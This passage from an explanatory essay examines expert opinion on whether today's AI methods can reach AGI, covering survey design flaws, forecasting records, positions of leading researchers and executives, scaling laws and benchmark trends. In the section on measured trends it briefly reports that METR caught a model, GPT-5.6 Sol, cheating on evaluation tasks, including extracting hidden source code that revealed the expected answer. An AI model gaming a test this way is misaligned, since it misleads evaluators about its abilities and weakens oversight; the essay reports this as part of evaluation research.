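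The experts had estimated a share of people, not a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question put to them, which was what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, and so answer 23%. The announcement would then have reported that answer as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which the panellist considered impossible.

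titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explains why even a careful reading doesn't recover the missing probability. Take someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to report it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. That is well above the person's real belief, and it is still not what LEAP asked for, because a chance that the panel as a whole picks "rapid" differs from the share of panellists who will.

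The institute corrected the report after this criticism. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The data are still in doubt, because nobody knows how many respondents read the question properly. The question came with three and a half pages of scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said publicly that he had misread it.

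The institute sensibly asked the question in a way that lets it score the forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, also argued that asking a stubborn person to predict what their peers will say is useful. titotal replied that one number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel, and suggested asking directly for the probability as well. Karger also said that the mistake has little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepts that one faulty question doesn't invalidate the rest.

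The range of answers offered can also mislead. Even LEAP's "slow" scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, so a panellist who expected less progress had no lower option. A survey on paradigms would have a similar problem if it offered the four degrees of change but no way to answer "I don't know" or "AGI isn't possible".

### Who answers, and who doesn't

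Fewer than one in six of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A low response rate biases the results only if those who decline think differently from those who accept. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to every author it could find an address for, offered $50, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong opinions. About 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. Software also assigned the questions at random, while AAAI let respondents choose their topics.

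Her team then looked up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Citation counts did not significantly affect forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task, but region did. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected this 11 years earlier than the others. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, so a complete sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

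The shortage of industry staff could matter more for a question about scaling, because most scaling happens in industry. Corporate researchers made up 19% of AAAI's respondents. If they were as reluctant to take part as those AI Impacts contacted, their true share would be about 31%. If only half of them doubted scaling, then about 82% of the other respondents did, and raising the corporate share to 31% would lower AAAI's 76% to about 72%. Both assumptions are guesses, but the result suggests that the shortage of industry staff is unlikely to have created the majority on its own.

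It also matters which experts a survey invites. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticizes Müller and Bostrom's survey because only 29 of its 170 respondents were leading AI experts, and the largest group, from an AGI conference, might be inclined to expect AGI early. That group did expect it earlier, but not by much. According to Müller and Bostrom, its median date for a 50% chance of a machine that can do most human jobs was 2040, compared with 2050 among the highly cited authors.

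The groups differed far more on other questions. The AGI group gave a median 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching that level, while the highly cited authors gave 50%. They also disagreed about whole brain emulation. Groups that predict similar dates can therefore have very different ideas about how AI will get there, and a sample good enough for a question about timing may be poor for one about method.

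It isn't obvious which experts to ask about paradigms. Engineers at large AI companies have seen their employers' unpublished results. Cognitive scientists know more about how people learn, which helps in judging what a machine still lacks. Neither group has much practice at forecasting, and Grace and colleagues note that experts in a subject often forecast it badly. A survey should publish each group's results separately, because an overall average depends on how many people from each group responded.

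### Do people answer in their own interest?

AI company staff and academics both have something to gain from their own answer being right. Company staff often own shares whose value depends on investors believing in scaling. Many academics have spent their careers on methods that scaled-up neural networks have displaced, and few universities can afford to train the largest models.

The evidence that this distorts surveys is mixed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. But the Forecasting Research Institute compared LEAP's computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists and found hardly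 any differences. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20.

LEAP's sample is larger, but only 20 of the 76 people in its industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so that group is a weak test of this suspicion. The interviews covered fewer people but concentrated on the companies in question. Neither study included a question about whether AGI needs a new paradigm.

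Even a clear difference in opinion between respondents at companies and universities wouldn't prove that financial interests caused it. People who believe in scaling are more likely to apply to companies that do it, so they may have held that opinion before they owned any shares. They may also know something that outsiders don't. A survey could partly separate these explanations by asking whether respondents formed their view before or after joining their employer.

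The people who run surveys have interests too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics object to the influence on AI policy of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time and takes a strong interest in the danger of AI causing human extinction. Grace replied that she could hardly prevent criticism of who she and her colleagues are, but that she had also written one of the best accounts of the arguments against that danger. AI Impacts has a better defence in its data. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar disaster as respondents overall, 5%, so enthusiasts didn't produce that result. A survey on paradigms could run the same check by comparing people who work on a rival to LLMs with everyone else.

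### How accurate have experts been?

Müller and Bostrom warn that predictions about AI are often inaccurate, citing a review by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They add that the predictions tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. If that is right, the forecasts contain very little information, because in good forecasts the predicted wait for a fixed event should shrink as time passes.

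Surveys of researchers don't fit the pattern so neatly. At a conference in 2006, 41% of those who voted said that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date for machines outperforming people at every task hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait got shorter. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers may have been right to change their minds, but if so, their 2022 forecasts were a poor guide. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when surveyors returned in 2019 to some of the 2016 respondents, their combined forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

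Nobody can score a forecast of AGI before AGI arrives, but forecasts about benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) can be checked much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters in an earlier tournament had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects), and QuALITY (questions that test understanding of long texts).

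LEAP's experts seem to have repeated the mistake. In 2025, only 23% of them predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared its hardest tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The 2023 AI Impacts forecasts for mathematics also look too slow. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems good enough for top journals within 22 years. Three years later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by a single model, many with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and journals have their own standards, so AI may not have reached the milestone yet, but it would be surprising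 if that took another 19 years.

### Does misjudging benchmarks mean misjudging paradigms?

Predicting how fast a benchmark score will rise is different from judging what a method can eventually do. A sceptic who thinks benchmarks mostly test what LLMs are good at could have predicted all these scores correctly and still think that AGI needs a new learning method. Scores can also rise because researchers add to the method, as they did with reasoning models, which didn't exist when the tournament took place in 2022. Someone who doubted that bigger versions of that year's models would master competition mathematics may have been right about scaling even though their forecast of the score was wrong.

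The errors count against some sceptics, depending on their reasons. If someone gave a low forecast because they expected investment to fall sharply, their error isn't evidence about whether AGI needs a new paradigm. But if they thought neural networks trained on text could never follow a long chain of reasoning, the result is evidence against one of their reasons for thinking a new paradigm is needed. LEAP collects written explanations with its forecasts, 1.7 million words in the first three rounds, so researchers could find out which kind of reason was more common among people who guessed too low.

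Until someone does that, the record justifies only a modest adjustment. When experts call it unlikely that AI will soon pass a particular test, especially in mathematics, readers have reason to suspect they are being too cautious. The record does not justify lowering AAAI's 76% by the same amount, because that figure is about one method and has no deadline, and because developers used more than scaling to reach the recent scores.

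### Why surveys are still worth having

AI Impacts makes the best case for these surveys, which is that nobody can avoid guessing about the future. A government deciding how strictly to regulate AI, or how much to spend on it, already relies on somebody's guess. Thousands of fairly well-informed public guesses are better than a few unstated ones. The average of many noisy estimates can also be more accurate than most of them individually. But averaging works less well when people share the same mistakes, as AI researchers may, because they read many of the same papers.

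Surveys are also useful for refuting claims about what experts believe. AAAI's result, for example, is strong evidence against the claim that most of its community expects scaling alone to produce AGI.

These questions help to show how much weight a particular result can bear:

- What exactly did respondents judge: scaling, today's methods with additions, or neural networks in general?
- What counted as AGI, and was there a deadline?
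- Did people give their own belief, or a prediction of what others will say?
- Did they give probabilities, or choose labels such as "unlikely"?
- Did anyone try a different wording, and how far did the answers move?
- How many people answered this particular question, how many received an invitation, and could they choose the topic?
- Are there separate results for company staff, academics and forecasters, and what does each group stand to gain?
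- How have the same group's earlier forecasts turned out?

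## Where do leading researchers and company heads stand?

Readers can check what named experts mean by AGI and find out who pays them, which they can't do with anonymous survey respondents. But few of these experts talk in terms of the four degrees of change, so placing them takes some interpretation. Those who expect to keep most of the present method and add one or two breakthroughs are the hardest to place.

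### Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given some of the shortest timelines for AGI. He prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means, roughly, a system that performs like a Nobel laureate across many fields. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Sarma and colleagues report that in January 2026 he predicted it within one to two years. He expects models that are good at coding and research to help build better ones. That makes him a proponent of incremental progress, at least until AI does AI research, when such systems could invent a new architecture themselves.

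In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling him in late 2025 that AGI is under-defined. Altman said he wished everyone could agree that we had already passed it and turn to superintelligence. If we have already passed AGI, the current paradigm was enough to reach it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2026 interview covered by the trade publication R&D World that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", apparently meaning that AI has come that far toward AGI. He expects AGI within a couple of years. The AGI he describes could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, but it would still be "jagged", with odd failures at things people find easy. His approach combines scaling with incremental extension. He is betting on one model architecture for text, speech and images,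 and on better pretraining to make the later training stages easier.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a company livestream in October 2025 that deep learning systems might be less than a decade away from superintelligence. He rejected only the need for the fourth degree, a departure from deep learning. The systems he described could still use a successor to the transformer.

Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists. His example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, so what he calls AGI falls well short of what most people mean by the term.

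Each of the five leads a company that sells AI models or the chips that run them, and those companies are worth more when investors believe the current approach will keep working.

### Hassabis in the middle

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", in areas such as continual learning, memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning. He thought scaling up existing ideas might provide these, but if pushed he would bet on needing something new. He was sure that large foundation models (pretrained networks such as Google's Gemini) would be a key component of the final system, but not that they would be the only one.

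Hassabis is somewhere between the second and third degrees on the four-degree scale. Better memory could be an incremental extension, but continual learning might not be, because he wants a technique that changes the model itself over time and says nobody has found one yet.

His standard for AGI is also much higher than Brockman's. It requires every human cognitive ability, including those needed to devise general relativity or create a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. A system could fail nearly all of these requirements and still count as AGI by Brockman's definition.

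Hassabis has changed his mind about the date, and quickly:

- In January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years.
- In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published in June, he put it at about 2030, give or take a year.
- By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal profile.

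He doesn't seem to have changed his view by lowering his standard for AGI, since the October profile still describes it as the full cognitive range of the human brain, though it doesn't mention physical skill. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of the change to progress with AI agents. It also reports that he admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI seriously.

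It is less clear whether he has changed his mind about the method. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports that in a later interview he put the chance of needing new ideas at 50/50, which would be a small move towards scaling. But the blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I* quotes him as saying that DeepMind splits its effort equally between scaling and innovation, and that he bets AGI will need both. The newsletter may have mistaken this split of effort for a probability.

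The newsletter also shows how easily a middle position can be counted as support for one side. Its heading describes the architecture of AGI as "90% solved", but that number doesn't appear in the words it quotes from Hassabis. On AAAI's question about scaling up current approaches, he could have been counted among the 76% who expressed doubt.

Hassabis's interests do not all depend on AGI arriving soon. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gains if Gemini leads to AGI. In August 2026 he stopped running DeepMind day to day and became Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair. He also heads Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs and raised $2.1 billion in May, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Isomorphic could succeed with specialised systems even if AGI came late.

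### Sutskever and Karpathy

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling. He co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning famous, and later co-founded OpenAI. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

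Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* overstates Sutskever's view by quoting this remark as an example of leading figures who consider scaling a dead end. Shortly after the interview, he explained on X that scaling the current approach would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. He hasn't said publicly what it is, but his emphasis on how well people learn suggests a new learning method, the third degree.

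Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He listed several missing abilities, including continual learning, and called the problems difficult but solvable. Both sceptics and optimists could cite his remarks. He later joked that his forecast was several times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with the views of people who dismiss the technology. Karpathy had left OpenAI in 2024, so he had less reason than Brockman to defend its strategy.

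### LeCun, Sutton and Silver want machines to learn differently

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning. In 2025, before leaving Meta, he said that nobody would get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". That claim alone is no stronger than Hassabis's position, but LeCun's research programme goes much further. He wants to replace models that predict words or pixels with JEPA, a design that predicts a compressed, abstract description of what comes next. This changes both the architecture and the training objective, so he belongs firmly in the third degree, though his approach is still deep learning.

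LeCun disagrees with Hassabis mainly about method, and their timelines have sometimes been close. In October 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it would take much longer. In January 2026 Hassabis forecast five to ten years.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs stop learning once they are in use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he complains that their weights never change after that point. According to the podcast's summary, he thinks LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience, and his long-term target is a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts. That mind would still be a neural network, so he too belongs in the third degree.

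Sutton's own account gives little support to R&D World's report that he "publicly reversed course" on LLMs. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he urged researchers to use search and learning, which improve with more computation, instead of building in human knowledge. Many people who believe in scaling LLMs later embraced the essay. Sutton now calls LLMs both a positive and a negative example of its lesson, because they made excellent use of computation but depend on a finite stock of human writing.

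David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, shares this outlook. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which he wrote with Sutton, his former teacher, predicts that agents will come to learn mostly from their own experience rather than from human data, with RL as the main method. Whether that counts as an extension depends on how much pretraining remains, but Silver's recent work puts him closer to Sutton than to Brockman.

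### Marcus and Chollet want explicit structure

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators" in an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in London. He favours hybrid systems with different parts for different jobs, and he doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. He built an AI company and sold it to Uber, but he is now best known as a critic, so his reputation depends partly on LLMs falling short.

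Marcus likes to cite Sutton's recent praise for his criticism of LLMs. The two agree about the problem but would solve it in nearly opposite ways. Marcus wants more built-in structure, which Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* warns against.

Marcus is closer to the rest of the field than his tone suggests. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic built to predict the structure of proteins and other molecules. Hassabis, who is interested in hybrid or "neuro-symbolic" systems, also cites AlphaFold as an example of one. On the four-degree scale, Marcus is on the border between the third and fourth degrees, depending on how much of the reasoning the neural network would do.

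François Chollet created the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In June 2024, before reasoning models existed, he claimed that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. TechRadar featured the claim as a "quote of the day" in October 2026 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

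Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well on his puzzles. Chollet called the result a surprising and important jump in capability but said o3 was not AGI. In January 2025 he and Mike Knoop announced Ndea, a company that would pursue program synthesis, in which a computer uses deep learning to guide its search for a short program that solves a problem. He still wants a different method, but his 2024 remark doesn't reliably show what he thinks of newer systems. If the programs do most of the reasoning, his approach belongs in the fourth degree.

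### Three people who are harder to place

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found deep learning, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. In August 2025 he said that 5 to 20 years was a reasonable bet for AGI, having once expected it to take 30 to 50. His forecast is compatible with any of the four degrees because it doesn't specify how AGI would be built.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is developing an alternative to today's AI agents, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. His motive is safety rather than scepticism about the current path, which he worries might succeed.

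Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is sceptical of many claims about LLMs. In early 2025 she wrote two essays on whether they contain genuine world models or only large collections of rules of thumb. Doubting that today's models understand the world doesn't settle how much would have to change to reach AGI. Mitchell has been more interested in better tests than in promoting a successor to LLMs.

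| Person | Date of statement | Change needed for AGI | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Incremental extension | Runs Anthropic |
| Sam Altman | Late 2025 | None, if AGI is already here | Runs OpenAI |
| Greg Brockman | 2026 | Incremental extension | President of OpenAI |
| Jakub Pachocki | October 2025 | Any of the first three degrees | OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | Extension or new learning method; pretrained models stay | Alphabet and Isomorphic Labs |
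| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Extension or new learning method | Co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | Probably a new learning method | Runs Safe Superintelligence |
| Richard Sutton | Undated podcast | New learning method | Co-founded Oak Lab |
| David Silver | 2025 | Probably a new learning method | Founded Ineffable Intelligence |
| Yann LeCun | 2025 | New architecture and training objective | Founded AMI Labs |
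| François Chollet | January 2025 | Program search guided by deep learning | Co-founded Ndea |
| Gary Marcus | October 2025 | Hybrid, close to a departure from deep learning | Reputation as a critic |
| Melanie Mitchell | Early 2025 | Unclear | Academic career |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2025 | Unclear | Left Google in 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | June 2025 | Unclear | Leads LawZero |

### RAND's three groups

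Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups. "Scaling maximalists" expect today's architectures, with more computing power and some incremental improvements, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think that deep learning is a sound foundation but needs more than scaling. Some of them expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while the more sceptical expect it in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept early dates for the technology but expect it to change the economy slowly.

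The third group answers a different question from the other two. Someone can think that scaling will produce AGI in 2029 and also that businesses will take 20 years to make good use of it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this and describe all three groups as ideal types whose views real people may combine.

The bigger problem is with the second group. Sarma and colleagues say its members disagree about whether the remaining work is "evolutionary or revolutionary", so some "paradigm shift advocates" don't expect a paradigm shift. Under this grouping, people who want new ideas are also supposed to expect a longer wait, but Hassabis doesn't fit that pattern. He thinks AGI needs breakthroughs, which would put him in the second group, but his date of 2028 or 2029 belongs to the first.

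Language models did most of the drafting, so the report's claims about individuals need checking. The report calls LeCun Meta's chief AI scientist, although he left in 2025. It places Marcus at the sceptical end of a group that believes AGI will be reached through deep learning, but the same sentence mentions his deep scepticism about how far deep learning can go. Its evidence for Marcus's view is an article from 2022. For Amodei's remarks at Davos in January 2026, it cites an essay he published that month, not a record of what he said there. These problems don't invalidate the grouping, but the report is a weak source for what any particular person thinks now.

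### Who has founded a company on an alternative?

Several of these researchers now run companies that depend on their being at least partly right. LeCun's AMI Labs is building world models. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which concentrates on reinforcement learning. Each company raised more than $1 billion in the first half of 2026. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and it raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no product and had publicly explained very little about its method. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton says in the Sequoia Capital interview that he had talked that same day with his hosts, who are venture capitalists, about investing.

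These companies give their founders a financial reason to criticise LLMs, just as Brockman has one to praise them. But most of the founders held their opinions before they started the companies, so the companies are good evidence that the founders mean what they say. LeCun had spent decades pushing for brain-inspired architectures before he founded AMI Labs, according to Transformer, and Sutton moved to Alberta in 2003 to work on reinforcement learning.

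These investments are much weaker evidence that the founders are right, or even that their investors think so. Suppose an investor gives a new laboratory a 10% chance of returning 30 times the money and a 90% chance of returning nothing. The expected return is three times the investment, so it makes sense to invest even though the company will probably fail. An alternative approach could also make money without being necessary for AGI. *Transformer* notes that world models already generate realistic images and help to train self-driving cars.

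The much larger sums spent on the current approach call for the same caution. Sarma and colleagues put the AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year, but point out that a company may spend simply because it fears a rival will get there first. Much of that hardware could also train a different kind of neural network. The large companies are also pursuing more than one method. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build very large world models of its own.

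## Why do some experts expect the current approach to reach AGI?

People who stand to profit from scaling may still be right about it, so their argument should be judged on its merits. They point to a regular relationship between a model's size and how well it predicts text, and to a long history of methods that use more computation outperforming cleverly designed ones. Measured practical ability is also rising fast, developers keep finding additions that fix old weaknesses, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. Each of these points faces a serious objection, and the whole case depends on developers being able to keep buying chips, power and data.

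### Scaling laws

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each one, which is its average prediction error per token. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The best fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

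Hoffmann's team tested their findings by building a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For those values, the size term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is about 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the two terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss is 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs a hundred times as much computation.

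Reducing the loss from 1.94 to 1.81 halves the part that developers can reduce, which is everything above E, from 0.247 to 0.124. The probability that the model typically gives the right token rises only from about 14% to about 16%, but a perfect predictor would reach only about 18%. Those who defend the expense usually argue that easy tokens contribute little to the remaining error, and that much of it comes from tokens that depend on knowing a rare fact or working something out, such as the number at the end of a calculation.

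The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the published exponents too heavily. Their fitting software had also stopped too early because they averaged the errors instead of adding them, as one of the team's lead authors confirmed. Their margin of error for one important quantity was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check on another chart and got a margin more than forty times as wide as the original.

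The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Reducible part, before | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible part, after | 0.124 | 0.069 |

The correction raises the estimated minimum loss but makes the rest of the loss shrink slightly faster, so it doesn't weaken the case for scaling. It also leaves unchanged the main practical finding that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

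The formula is less reliable for models much larger than the ones it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew. Using it to forecast the models of 2030 requires extrapolating a very long way.

### Does better prediction bring general ability?

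Lower loss doesn't guarantee improvement at any particular skill, so it isn't the same as general ability. Chinchilla used the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, and predicted text better in every collection that Hoffmann and colleagues compared. It also averaged 67.5% on the MMLU exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. Yet it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Chance may explain part of this, since some subjects have only about a hundred questions.

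Shah and colleagues cite research showing that computation predicts a model's combined score across many benchmarks fairly well. This is good evidence that larger models are more capable overall. But a combined score can hide a severe weakness, and AGI, on most definitions, has few of those. The score also leaves out any ability that no benchmark covers.

Genewein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think prediction could lead to general intelligence. In a mathematical theory called Universal AI, the ideal agent combines a predictor that can learn any computable pattern with a planner that uses its predictions to choose actions. A network pretrained on the whole internet is a crude version of the predictor and gets closer to the ideal with scale. RL, search and agent software could then supply the planning. If this is right, the current approach already has roughly the right parts.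 But no computer could run the ideal agent, so we can't use the theory to work out how close a real network will get to it. Genewein and colleagues also call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He explains that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving, while methods built on human expertise improve only when experts add something.

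According to Transformer, researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program could use only what the doctors could put into words. Sutton's own examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where general methods based on search or learning overtook specialised ones once there was enough computing power. Shah and colleagues add a newer example from computer vision. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than the networks that used to dominate the field, and they outperformed those networks only when trained on far more than a million pictures.

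The lesson is easy to overstate. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, even chess, no matter how much computing power it has. More computation led to breakthroughs only after researchers found ways to search more efficiently, such as learning to estimate which positions were worth examining.

It is also unclear whether the lesson counts in favor of LLMs. Sutton thinks it does only in part, because they depend on human writing. The history of Go supports his doubt. DeepMind's first champion program began by studying human games, but later versions reached a superhuman level by playing only against themselves. Text could likewise turn out to be a starting point that later systems don't need. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and know the result of each. Most of life isn't like that,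 which is a good reason to start from what people have written. Someone can accept all of Sutton's examples and still expect a different learning method to outperform LLMs.

### Measured trends

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

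According to the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) in about ten months. Many of the shortest AGI forecasts are based on this extrapolation.

METR gives reasons for caution about its time-horizon estimates. A correction in March cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such cases. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November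 update on public models, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the tasks are misleading because a benchmark can be scored automatically only if its tasks have definite right answers, and real work is messier. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks there than the forecasts imply. He also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. That finding covers only a few months at one company, and Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. Still, his objection is strong because AGI would have to do the messy work too.

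The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale, so Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

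An overall score can hide differences between skills, however. Astra leads the overall index and has a record score of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. The scale is also arbitrary, and nobody knows what score would correspond to AGI, or whether any score would, since a model can gain points without improving at anything the benchmarks leave out.

### The record of additions

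These trends came from scaling combined with reasoning training, tools and longer computation at the time of use. The success of these additions is probably the best evidence for incremental progress. LLMs used to be bad at arithmetic and lacked recent facts, so developers gave them code interpreters and search engines. When LLMs made careless mistakes in long problems, developers used RL to train them to work through the steps and check them.

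Some of these methods rely on repeated attempts. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 63% in 100 independent attempts and over 99% in 500. A proof checker or a set of software tests can then pick out the correct answer, and developers can use it to train the next model. Shah and colleagues cite several studies in which performance rose smoothly with the computation used for such methods.

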